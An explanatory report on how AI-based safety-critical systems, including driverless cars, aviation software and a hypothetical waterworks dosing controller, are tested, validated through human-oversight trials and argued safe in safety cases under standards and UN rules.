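Staged scenarios let engineers test a car in rare situations without waiting for them to occur. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system demonstrated 6 of 14 basic driving competencies and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The tests also exposed dangerous situations that nobody had known it couldn't handle. Showing that a system is this unsafe takes far less testing than showing that one is safe, because a few crashes are enough evidence.

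A list of scenarios never covers everything, so engineers have to argue that they have covered enough. They can divide the operating conditions by features such as road layout, lighting, weather and what other road users do, then check how many combinations they have tested. Each new feature multiplies the number of combinations. Engineers can also track how often test drives reveal a kind of situation not yet on the list. If new kinds keep appearing, the list is not complete enough.

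A simulator can cover millions of miles overnight and include collisions with pedestrians without hurting anyone. The results are evidence of safety only if the car would behave the same way on a road. In *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) treat the gap between simulation and reality as a risk. They recommend returning to real vehicles gradually and correcting both the simulator and the driving system along the way.

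To establish a simulator's credibility, engineers run the same scenarios on a track and in simulation and compare results such as braking distances and the distance at which the software first detects a pedestrian. These scenarios must differ from the ones they used to tune the simulator, since it will reproduce those. The comparison also holds only for the conditions it covered. A simulator can predict braking accurately and still be wrong about how raindrops on a lens affect a neural network. The EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles require manufacturers who rely on simulation to document its credibility.

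### Data and unfamiliar inputs

Safety assurance has to cover the training data as well as the learned component, because the component's performance depends on that data. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) examines a neural network that estimates how much charge a car battery holds. A wrong estimate can lead to overcharging, overheating and, in extreme cases, a fire. The training data should be relevant, representative and as complete and free of errors as possible. For example, data from new batteries in mild weather would be of little use for estimating the charge of an old battery in cold weather.

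If engineers put images from the same drive into both the training and test sets, the model will score too well because the test images closely resemble those it was trained on. If people mislabelled 1 percent of the test images, engineers cannot use them to confirm an error rate of 0.1 percent without first correcting the labels.

Skoglund and colleagues also used fault injection, disturbing the sensor signals to test how the battery network responded. This shows whether a small measurement error can cause a dangerous error in the estimate.

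Since data can't cover every situation, some systems check whether each input resembles the training data. A typical detector measures how far an input lies from the training examples, often using the network's internal representation, and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a set limit. To test the detector, engineers can leave one condition, such as snow, out of the training data and count how many snow images trigger the alarm. They must also count false alarms on ordinary images. At ten images a second, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent means 36 false alarms an hour, too many for a car to stop each time.

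### Formal verification

Testing checks a system's behaviour on a sample of inputs, whereas formal verification proves that a statement holds for every input in a given range. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University applied formal verification to an experimental system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Its 45 small networks each take five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and recommend whether to turn. The researchers proved that most of the networks never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching.

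Each network has 300 units that either pass on a signal or output zero. Once the program knows which units are active, it only has to solve a set of linear equations. But there are 2<sup>300</sup> combinations of active and inactive units, a number with 91 digits. The program therefore has to rule out most combinations without examining each one, and some proofs still took hours.

Newer tools can handle some image networks with millions of parameters, but they usually prove only that tiny changes to one image do not change the answer. Nobody can write a formula for what a pedestrian looks like, so nobody can state mathematically that a network detects all pedestrians. Ullrich and colleagues concluded in 2024 that formal proofs of safety could not be expected for the complex AI in modern automated cars. It is more realistic to prove properties of a small component, such as a controller with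 a few numerical inputs, although such a proof doesn't cover a faulty sensor that sends the wrong numbers.

### Standards for cars

Carmakers use three standards. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which concerns faults such as a broken sensor or a programming mistake. ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs without a fault, for instance when a camera works as designed but low sun hides a cyclist. Manufacturers that follow it set an acceptable level of risk, search for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, test both known and unknown scenarios, and keep monitoring cars on the road. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on the AI itself, including its data, training and testing.

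In the battery example, Skoglund and colleagues apply ISO/PAS 8800 to the neural network and ISO 26262 to the conventional parts around it, including a simple monitor that uses voltage and temperature to block dangerous charge estimates. Engineers have to prove less about the network when the monitor can block more of these estimates.

Werling and colleagues argue that these standards are not enough for a car that drives without supervision. Under ISO 26262, engineers should fix every error they find, but a system that recognises pedestrians will always make some errors. Under ISO 21448, they should break down the acceptable risk for the whole car into requirements for its parts, but the standard is vague about how. ISO/PAS 8800 takes these requirements as given. BMW filled the gap with its own method, which combines measured failure rates for the parts with simulations of the whole car.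 Werling works for BMW and has an interest in presenting the method favourably, but the gap is real, since Pai's calculation for the aircraft sign detector addresses it too.

### Learning assurance in aviation

Aviation has traditionally assured software by controlling how people develop it. The more serious the consequences of an error, the more thoroughly developers have to document, review and test the code. They do not estimate how often the software will fail. A neural network does not fit this approach well, because it has no hand-written rules to review.

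The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed "learning assurance". Developers define the operating conditions in detail and show that the data represent them. They then document the training and verify the trained model on separate data. They verify it again after converting it to run on the aircraft's computer, because the conversion may round numbers or simplify the network.

Learning assurance puts more emphasis than the car standards on tracing every step from the operating conditions through the data to the installed model. ISO 21448 puts more emphasis on finding unknown scenarios on the road, which suits cars better because roads are less controlled than airspace. Pai notes that EASA's 2024 guidance does not explain how a safety target for the aircraft leads to a numerical limit for the model. ISO 21448 shares this weakness.

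EASA began to turn its guidance into formal rules in November 2025, when it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and ways to comply with them. The public could comment until February 2026. The proposal sets out a general framework, which EASA planned to apply to individual fields of aviation in a second proposal in 2026.

### What the driverless fleets show

Waymo has by far the most published evidence from driverless cars. According to its safety data page, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in five American urban areas by the end of June 2026. The table compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers. The intervals are based on the crash counts implied by Waymo's figures and don't include uncertainty in the human rate.

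| Crashes with | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any airbag deployed | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The interval for serious injuries is the widest because Waymo had only about 3 such crashes, while average human drivers would have had about 58. An earlier study by Waymo, covering 56.7 million miles, found 96 percent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, with an interval of 87 to 99 percent.

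These intervals account only for chance, and a poorly chosen human baseline could cause a larger error. For its baseline, Waymo uses police crash records for passenger vehicles in the same areas, leaves out motorways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It could not adjust for the time of day. For injury crashes, it raises the human rate to include the 32 percent that drivers do not report. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74 percent instead of 82.

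*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read the crash reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to Smart Cities Dive, Waymo had 1.28 of these crashes per million miles, 68 percent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. The reduction ranged from 76 percent in Phoenix to 35 percent in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher than that of human drivers. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that the San Francisco figure might partly reflect inconsistencies in what counts as reportable.

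The institute compared all the crashes that Waymo was supposed to report with those that human drivers reported. About half of human drivers' crashes go unreported, so the comparison probably makes Waymo look worse than it is. In the full study, *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) had to judge the crashes from written accounts, a method they consider unsustainable as fleets grow.

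The companies write those crash accounts themselves. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model read the accounts from all American operators. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other party, but the language model reached that conclusion from the text in only 7 of them.

Jang also found that about half of the driverless cars that crashed were empty. Because an empty car has no occupants to injure, this explained about 42 percent of the difference in how often crashes of human-driven and driverless cars caused injuries. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as its reduction in injury crashes. That is a good answer for the comparison per mile, though empty cars may still account for some of the reduction in injuries.

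The average human driver is the right baseline for estimating how many injuries the cars prevent if they replace typical driving. Some also object that this standard is too low, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be more demanding, but nobody records how many miles they drive.

The results also apply only where Waymo drives. Analysts caution that its cars use only urban roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Other American operators do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

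None of this yet shows whether Waymo's cars reduce deaths. Their total mileage is close to the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, but that calculation applies only if there are no deaths, and people have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. In one fatal crash in January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo. The national death rate is also not a fair baseline for city driving, because it includes motorways and rural roads. Waymo says its cars have driven too few miles for it to detect a difference in fatal crashes.

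### Why an update can invalidate the evidence

Waymo's 271.3 million miles also combine many versions of its software. The total is good evidence that the company has been putting safe cars on the road, but weaker evidence that its latest version is safe. Waymo relies on separate tests to approve each new version.

Ullrich and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a model makes its earlier validation obsolete. Retraining can change any of the network's answers. Changes elsewhere in the system can matter too, because a new camera, for example, may produce slightly different colours and so give an unchanged network inputs unlike those in its tests.

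Engineers usually rerun their old tests after an update, which can reveal whether known problems have returned. But if they try 50 versions and keep the one that scores best on the same test, they partly select for luck, so they need fresh test data for the final check. Some evidence may still be valid after an update if the engineers can show that the change does not affect it, for example because new passenger-display software cannot influence the driving.

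Statistical evidence from the road is the hardest to replace. Waymo's cars drove roughly 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. At that pace, the fleet would need about 16 months to drive 275 million miles, so a company that updates its driving software every few months would never drive that far on a single version.

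## Testing whether human control works

Safety analyses often assume that an operator responds correctly to nine alarms out of ten. That assumption is harder to test than a valve's reliability, because people tire, differ from one another, learn from the test and perform better when watched.

To verify a requirement that depends on people, engineers have to state it precisely enough that a trial could prove it wrong. For "The operator can override the dosing controller", someone can simply press the button and check that the pump responds. "The operator will override a dangerous dose" needs repeated trials, and before running them engineers must decide which doses count as dangerous, how quickly the operator has to act, how often the operator must succeed, and what else the operator will be doing.

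### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of testing oversight. In the first, an auditor uses a checklist to confirm that the overseers know about automation bias, have had adequate training and have a stop button. This is cheap, but a waterworks could satisfy every item even if its night staff miss every wrong chemical dose the system sets. The second is an experiment in which overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers count how many bad outputs they detect and correct. This measures effectiveness directly, but it requires expertise in research with people, and the result may not hold in another workplace.

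Langer and colleagues suggest adding an experiment when a checklist gives unclear results. This seems too lenient for physical hazards, because a checklist can give a clear pass to oversight that does not work. A better rule would require trials wherever a safety analysis relies on the operator to prevent serious harm.

Trials of human oversight are easily left out of compliance checks, as one set proposed for the EU AI Act shows. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) divides ways of verifying compliance into controls, such as documents and procedures, and tests, which measure how a system behaves. It classifies all seven of its checks on human oversight as controls: manual override, supervisory control, governance, informed consent, user preferences, opting in or out, and audit trails. It treats even supervisory control this way,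 although that check concerns whether people can supervise the system and intervene when necessary.

One research proposal for assessing AI systems lists seven checks on technical robustness. Five are tests, including stress testing and deliberate fault injection, and the other two are backup equipment and the fallback to a human. An assessor who followed the proposal would therefore inject faults to see whether the software recovers, but not whether the operator notices. The proposal allows for other approaches, so an assessor could add trials that test the operator.

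### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that overseers are effective only if they have causal power, access to knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. In their view, the first three together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. Each of the four conditions suggests a way to test it, though they do not propose a test for each.

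Causal power is the ability to change what happens. An overseer may appear to have it but lack it because the stop button is broken or the organisation ignores their decisions. To test causal power at a waterworks, engineers can have the most junior operator on the night shift switch to manual without phoning anyone for permission, and time how long the pump takes to respond. They can repeat this in every operating mode, including with the AI frozen. Lack of power may also affect how people see their role. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than those who had one.

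An overseer with access to knowledge understands the situation well enough to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it. Engineers can test this by pausing a simulation at an unexpected moment, blanking the screens and asking the overseer for the current dose, the trend in turbidity and what they expect to happen in the next half hour.

People have self-control if they can decide on an action and carry it out. Boredom can weaken it, as in Sterz and colleagues' example of a job overseeing autonomous vehicles that is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Exhaustion can weaken it too, so a test should place similar faults in the first and last hours of a shift, by day and by night, and compare the results.

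Fitting intentions are the hardest to test, because an overseer has to want to reduce the risk even when nobody is watching. A simulated fault can include a reason not to act, such as a reservoir that will run low if the operator closes the works. Sterz and colleagues warn that people may avoid overriding a system if they then have to file a report justifying it, so a works could also check its records to see whether overrides fell after it introduced such reports.

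### Real crews in simulated nuclear control rooms

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, expects companies to test new control rooms with operators before it accepts the design. Its criteria are in the *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model (NUREG-0711)*, and the process has seven main steps:

1. Engineers choose a varied sample of situations, including normal operation, accidents and failures of the instruments. Some require the crew to monitor an automatic system that matters to safety, and others confront it with a burst of work after a quiet period. The sample must not favour scenarios that the engineers expect to go well.
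2. They script each scenario in detail, including the answers that people outside the control room will give if the crew phones them.
3. They check that the simulator reproduces the real controls, alarms, delays, lighting and noise.
4. They recruit licensed operators, not instructors or engineers. They exclude anyone from the design organisation or from earlier evaluations, and do not select crews for being especially good.
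5. The crews train until their performance stops improving, but do not practise the test scenarios.
6. People who had no part in the design run the trials. They vary the order of the scenarios and record the state of the plant, the crew's actions and errors, its workload and its understanding of the situation.
7. They compare the results with criteria set in advance. If a crew fails a pass/fail measure, the company must resolve the problem before the design is acceptable.

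The NRC's example of a difficult diagnosis is a steam generator tube that bursts when the radiation monitors have also failed. Radioactive water leaks from the reactor side to the steam side. Without radiation readings, which would be the clearest sign of the leak, the crew has to infer it from slight changes in pressure and water level that could have other causes. Operators face a similar problem when an AI gives the wrong dose because of a faulty sensor.

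The NRC doesn't prescribe a number of crews or trials, but the company must justify its conclusions statistically and logically, and allow for performance varying more in real operation than in the tests. It must also document the tests' limitations. For example, a simulator may not recreate the real conflict between safety and production, which makes crews' intentions difficult to test even with excellent equipment.

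### Testing medical devices with their users

Medical device makers use a similar method with smaller scenarios. FDA detailed the method in 2016 guidance, which it reissued in August 2026 as *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026). Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) reports no fundamental change in what FDA expects from validation testing.

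The manufacturer first identifies the critical tasks, which are those where a mistake could cause serious harm. If an AI proposes insulin doses, for example, rejecting a dangerous proposal would be a critical task. The manufacturer then tries to remove the hazards by changing the design, and tests the final version of the device with at least 15 people from each group of users, such as nurses and patients. The manufacturer's own employees normally can't take part.

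Participants get the same training as real users, then wait between an hour and several days to allow for forgetting. They then perform all the critical tasks in realistic conditions, which may include dim light or several alarms. Observers record what they do and interview them afterwards, but may not ask them to think aloud during the test, since that would change how they use the device.

A system should pass only if the test reveals no mistakes that could cause serious harm and that a better design could prevent or make less likely. If the test does reveal one, the manufacturer has to provide evidence that its change works, not just promise more training or clearer instructions.

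A test with 15 people can find many design problems but can't establish that the error rate is low. If one user in ten would make a certain mistake, the test has a 79 percent chance of revealing it. Even if all 15 people succeed, the manufacturer can be 95 percent confident only that at least 82 percent of users would. Lenz (2026) reports in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Submissions* that it was also often unclear which devices needed testing. In May 2026, FDA issued separate guidance under which the information it expects in a submission depends on risk.

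### When people feel sure but miss the error

Nuclear and medical testers observe what people do because people are poor judges of their own oversight. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each supervised an AI agent on six tasks that involved writing short computer programs. The agent's program was correct in two tasks, had an error that made the supplied checks fail in two, and had a silent error that passed those checks in the other two. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

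Participants fixed the silent error in 28 (39 percent) of the 71 tasks with usable results. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when they fixed the error and 4.12 when they did not. An employer could hardly have used these ratings to tell who was catching errors.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants checked the agent's work beyond what was compulsory, but often in ways that could not reveal the error, such as rerunning the supplied example. One program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a charge and an equal refund would expose this, because the balance should be zero, but a test with a cancelled charge would not. In five tasks, participants produced evidence of the error but did not recognise it. Counting an overseer's checks is therefore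 a poor substitute for counting the errors they catch.

Seeing the agent fail seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came right after a visible one, but 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the evidence is weak.

The 39 percent figure is weak evidence of how many wrong doses a waterworks operator would catch. Within the study, the share of people who fixed the error ranged from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on another. The participants were not professional overseers, and nobody could get hurt. An operator has more training and may have independent instruments, which should help. But four of the six programs contained errors, whereas a dosing AI might work correctly for months, making its operator less alert.

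The finding about confidence probably generalizes better, since all the clinicians interviewed in the knee-scan experiment also denied that the AI had misled them. A test of overseers should therefore directly measure whether they detect errors, and it should include many kinds of error.

### A test for the overseers of a dosing controller

Suppose a waterworks wants to count its operators as a safeguard that fails at most one time in ten. A dangerous dose takes 60 minutes to affect the water leaving the works, and the plant needs 20 minutes to respond to a correction, so they have 40 minutes to notice the problem and act.

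Engineers build a simulator with the same screens and controls as the works, then program failures into it. For example, a turbidity sensor sticks at a low reading, a storm exceeds anything in the training data, a delivery driver fills the tank with a different coagulant, or the pump delivers less than the screen shows. Some doses should be only just dangerous, because large errors are easier to notice. They must count failures that trigger an alarm separately from those that don't.

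Testers should also run each scenario without an operator. If the automatic shutdown would have protected the town anyway, the fact that an operator caught the problem is not evidence that the operator added protection.

The workload should be realistic, with the usual phone calls, paperwork and minor alarms, and no more staff than the works has at night. Failures should be rare. If one eight-hour shift in four contains a failure, 29 failures take 116 shifts, or 928 hours in the simulator. This is expensive, and failures would still be far more common than with a good controller. People miss a larger share of failures when failures are rarer, so the test will probably overestimate the share that operators catch in service.

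| Measure | What observers record | Example of a pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Whether the operator recognises that the dose is wrong | At least 90% of failures, with 95% confidence |
| Time | Minutes from the start of the failure to the operator's action | No more than 40 for a catch to count |
| Correct action | Whether the operator restores a safe dose or closes the works | Required for a catch to count |
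| Needless intervention | Harmful changes to correct doses, and unnecessary closures | Fewer than one in 25 shifts without a failure |

The last measure is necessary because an operator who closed the works at every doubtful reading would catch every failure but leave the town without water. If there are no needless interventions in the 87 shifts without a failure, the rate of needless interventions can be put below about one in 29 shifts with 95 percent confidence.

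When an operator misses a failure, the engineers need to find out why. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between relevant information that was unavailable, information the operator didn't notice and information the operator misinterpreted. At the waterworks, the remedy might be another sensor in the first case, a clearer display in the second and better training in the third.

### How many failures to seed

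If the operators catch all the failures in 29 independent trials, the works can be 95 percent confident that they catch at least 90 percent of failures. Operators who caught exactly 90 percent would have a 4.7 percent chance of catching all 29, since 0.9<sup>29</sup> is 0.047. With 28 trials the chance would be 5.2 percent, just above the 5 percent limit for 95 percent confidence.

Catching 27 out of 30 failures is also 90 percent, but it is much weaker evidence than catching 29 out of 29. The usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 74 to 98 percent. The one-sided lower bound, which is the fair comparison with 29 out of 29, is 76 percent. A cautious analyst would assume that operators miss about one failure in four instead of one in ten.

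Good operators, like good driving systems, can easily fail a test that allows no misses. Operators who catch 97 percent of failures have a 41 percent chance of catching 29 in a row. The works could decide beforehand to allow one miss in 46 trials, which gives the same assurance and raises these operators' chance of passing to 60 percent. Allowing three misses would require 76 trials for the same assurance.

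Trials are independent only if one result does not affect the next. Five failures in one evening would not be independent, since a team that has just found one will be looking for another. The works should spread the trials over many shifts and include all its teams. One team may still be weak even if the overall result is good. If a team catches five failures out of five, that supports a detection rate of only 55 percent for that team.

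### Drills and retesting

Operators who pass a test may perform worse two years later, particularly if the AI has left them little to do. Nuclear plants must monitor performance in a way that reveals any decline before it endangers safety, for example during regular simulator training, but the NRC does not expect them to repeat the full validation periodically.

A waterworks with six teams could seed one unannounced failure per team each month, giving 72 trials a year. If the teams missed no more than two of the 72, the results would support a detection rate of at least 90 percent. One month's results are less informative. If the true rate fell from 95 to 80 percent, the six teams would still have a 26 percent chance of detecting every failure that month.

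Drills in the real control room are more realistic than simulator sessions but can be dangerous. An operator may believe a false reading and change a correct dose, or dismiss a real emergency as another drill. The works would have to keep the operator's commands from reaching the pump during the drill, and have a second person watch the real plant and end the drill if anything goes wrong. If it cannot do both reliably, it should use the simulator.

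Langer and colleagues say it is an open question how often to retest, and whether every software update or change of staff should trigger a retest. NRC's approach to plant modifications offers a starting point. NRC expects a review of validation if a change may alter operators' tasks, increase their workload or interfere with the controls and procedures they use, but it may not require new trials if the effect is minor. Habits matter too, because someone who has used an old screen for years may press the wrong button on a new one.

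By this standard, the waterworks would need to retest its operators after changing the alarm layout, but not after changing the colour scheme of the monthly reports. Retraining the model also calls for a retest, which is easy to overlook because the screens stay the same. If the new model makes different mistakes, operators may no longer recognise them, and if it makes fewer, operators may become less watchful. The works should at least repeat the silent-failure trials, using failures of the new model.

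Staff changes require a different kind of retest. The controller and its screens are the same, so the works doesn't need to validate them again, but the earlier result doesn't show how well an untested recruit would perform. Before working a night shift alone, the recruit should face several silent failures in the simulator and take over manual dosing during a simulated storm. The works should also repeat some of the team trials if it reduces the number of people on a shift, even if everyone who remains has passed before.

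## The safety case and who examines it

A safety case combines the results of tests, calculations and trials into one argument that a system is safe enough. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas platforms after explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. A company may not operate a platform until the regulator accepts its safety case. A government agency may examine an AI system, or the manufacturer may pay a private body to do it, but some systems go into use without any outside examination.

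### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the trip works at least 99 times in 100". Evidence is the recorded facts that support a claim, such as test results. An argument explains why the evidence is enough, or why several smaller claims together support a larger one. An assumption is something the argument needs but the case does not prove. Counter-evidence is any fact that makes a claim less likely to be true.

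A waterworks with an AI dosing controller could make this short case about one hazard, badly treated water reaching the town because the controller set too low a dose:

| Part of the case | Content | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | This happens at most once in 2,000 years | The three claims below |
| Claim about the controller | It sets a dangerously low dose at most 0.2 times a year | No dangerous dose when engineers replayed 15 years of records from similar works, none of them used in training |
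| Claim about the operator | The operator corrects at least nine dangerous doses in ten in time | 29 catches in 29 simulator trials |
| Claim about the automatic trip | It closes the filters at least 99 times in 100 | Component fault data and regular tests |
| Assumption | The operator and the trip do not fail for the same reason | Separate turbidity meters |

The 0.2 comes from the rule of three, since 15 years without a dangerous dose support a rate of at most 3/15 a year. The argument then multiplies the rate by the two failure probabilities:

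0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0002 a year

That is once in 5,000 years, which meets the target with some room to spare.

An examiner might find in the maintenance log that the trip failed in 2 of its last 40 tests. This counter-evidence suggests a failure probability of 0.05 instead of 0.01, which raises the result to 0.001 a year, or once in 1,000 years, and the case fails. It also fails if the examiner doubts that simulator trials predict what a tired night shift will do and gives the operator no credit, because the result becomes once in 500 years. If both turbidity meters draw water through one pipe that can clog, multiplying the probabilities is wrong. The waterworks can improve the design or find better evidence, but it cannot leave out the two failed tests.

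### AMLAS and UL 4600

The claim about the controller needs a supporting argument of its own, because a model can do well on old records for bad reasons. Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published a method for building one in 2021, called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). It has six stages, shown here for the dosing model:

1. **Scoping.** Engineers describe the model's role and operating conditions, and take from the analysis of the whole works the safety requirement that the model has to meet.
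2. **Safety requirements.** They translate this into something they can measure on the model. For example, the predicted dose must never be more than 10 percent below the dose that laboratory tests call for, even if a sensor reads slightly wrong.
3. **Data.** They specify what the data must contain, such as enough storms, and collect three separate sets: one for training, one for the developers' own tests and one for verification.
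4. **Learning.** The developers choose a type of model, justify the choice, train it and test it on the second set.
5. **Verification.** People with some independence from the developers test the model on the third set, which the developers have not seen. They may also prove some properties mathematically.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the model, check that it still meets its requirements with the real sensors and pumps, and decide how the works will detect and tolerate its errors.

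AMLAS provides an outline argument for each stage, which the engineers complete with their own claims and evidence. They return to an earlier stage when they find a problem, for instance if verification shows that the data contained too few storms.

The method starts from the analysis of the works, so if that analysis overlooked a hazard, the model can still be dangerous even when all six stages go well. Hawkins and colleagues wrote AMLAS for supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. An AI that learns by trial and error, like the one at the ENEOS plant, therefore needs an adapted version.

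UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers the safety case for a whole autonomous product, mainly driverless vehicles. It addresses maintenance, suppliers and passenger behaviour as well as the model. AMLAS tells engineers what to do in what order, while UL 4600 mainly lists topics and known pitfalls that the case must address. If a topic does not apply, the manufacturer must explain why. This makes it harder to leave out an awkward hazard, although a long list can tempt people to write only a sentence about each item. UL 4600 requires an independent assessment but sets no pass/fail thresholds for driving performance. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) reports that the standard is voluntary in the United States, that Singapore approves driverless vehicles on a safety case for each set of operating conditions, and that Australia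 is designing a national system around a mandatory safety case.

### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted safety-case rules for cars that drive themselves at Level 3 or above. It voted twice on the same requirements because two international agreements cover partly different countries (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). UN Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement with 62 parties, including EU countries and Japan. Global Technical Regulation 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, Canada and China.

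Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent it to the 62 parties on 30 July, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them (at least 13) object by the end of January 2027. That many objections are unlikely after a unanimous vote.

The rules have four main parts:

| Part | What the manufacturer does | What the examiner does |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Runs documented processes for managing safety, from development until the cars leave service | Audits the processes |
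| Test environments | Shows that its simulators, test tracks and road tests give credible results | Judges whether they are suitable |
| Safety case | Presents claims, arguments and evidence for each automated driving feature | Reviews the case and may run its own tests |
| Monitoring in service | Records data, investigates events and reports them | Receives the reports |

The car must perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" and be free from unreasonable risk. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's account of the January draft, notes that the draft set no quantitative performance requirements. Some of its qualitative requirements are very strict, such as the rule that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group told the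 forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

Suppose a manufacturer wants approval for a driverless shuttle and claims that the shuttle gives way to pedestrians at night in the rain. The manufacturer simulates 100,000 crossings, varying the pedestrian's speed, clothing and position. It repeats a few hundred on a wet track with dummies, partly to check that the simulated cameras detect people at the same distance as the real ones. Then it drives the shuttle on public roads at night to look for situations missing from the simulation, such as a person pushing a wheelchair from behind a parked van. In the safety case, the manufacturer has to explain why these results together support the claim.

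The examiner can ask where the list of situations came from, whether the manufacturer reported every simulated collision and who decided the simulator was realistic enough. It can also choose where to put a dummy on the track. But if the simulation showed one collision in 50,000 crossings, the examiner could not tell from the rules whether that rate is acceptable. The manufacturer has to argue that a careful human would do no better, and the examiner has to decide whether to accept that argument.

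Under the 1958 agreement, the examiner is a national type-approval authority that can refuse approval before sale. According to the Straits Times report, other countries under the agreement accept an approved vehicle without further controls. When Switzerland asked whether their authorities would have the same powers over the approval, the United Kingdom's representative answered that only the authority granting it would. One country can therefore decide which vehicles are allowed on the road in dozens of others, and a manufacturer can choose where to apply.

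The 1998 agreement has no mutual recognition, and each country decides how to use the rules. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) says that the examiner under this agreement may be a designated assessor, depending on the country. The United States has no such examiner, because manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator acts mainly after sale. *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2026) points out that the risk of bad evidence arises at different stages in the two systems. Type approval depends mostly on the test records and files that the authority sees before sale, while self-certification depends mostly on the reports that reach the regulator afterwards.

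### For and against rules with few pass marks

A fixed test is easy to check but covers few situations. A shuttle that brakes for a dummy crossing at 5 km/h in daylight may still hit a cyclist in fog, and engineers who know the test can tune the system to pass it. A limit written in 2026 may suit cameras and radar but not the sensors that replace them. With a safety case, the manufacturer has to look for situations that are dangerous for its own design, and the examiner can question anything that seems weak. Sidley adds that countries with different approval systems can all use safety cases.

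Critics from opposite sides say that the central requirement cannot be measured. The consumer group Consumer Reports (2026) told the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, that comparison with a hypothetical driver is not sufficient without objective criteria. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers, objected that the draft does not define the human baseline or how to show equivalence. It also said that nobody can tell when a manufacturer has tested enough "reasonably foreseeable" situations, which leaves an endless number to test.

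They disagree about the remedy. Consumer Reports wants independent experts to evaluate each case, because safety cases may otherwise become "unreviewed self-attestations". The Alliance prefers that the regulator audit documents and concentrate on cars already on the road. It argues that no country has the technical capacity for reviews as deep as the draft proposes, and that the draft sets no deadline for a decision and provides no way to appeal. Carmakers have an interest in lighter review, but the point about capacity is hard to dismiss. The Dutch authority spent more than 18 months on Tesla's supervised system, which still has a driver to catch its errors. However, a shortage of examiners would also be a reason to hire more.

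The Alliance also found gaps in the rules for examiners. The draft did not specify how often to audit a safety management system or what qualifications auditors need. It required an independent review of the safety case but did not make clear whether the reviewer could be an employee, and it let each country choose whether to run confirmatory tests. These comments concern the January draft. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), most changes between the April text and the adopted text were editorial, but some affected fallback requirements and data recording.

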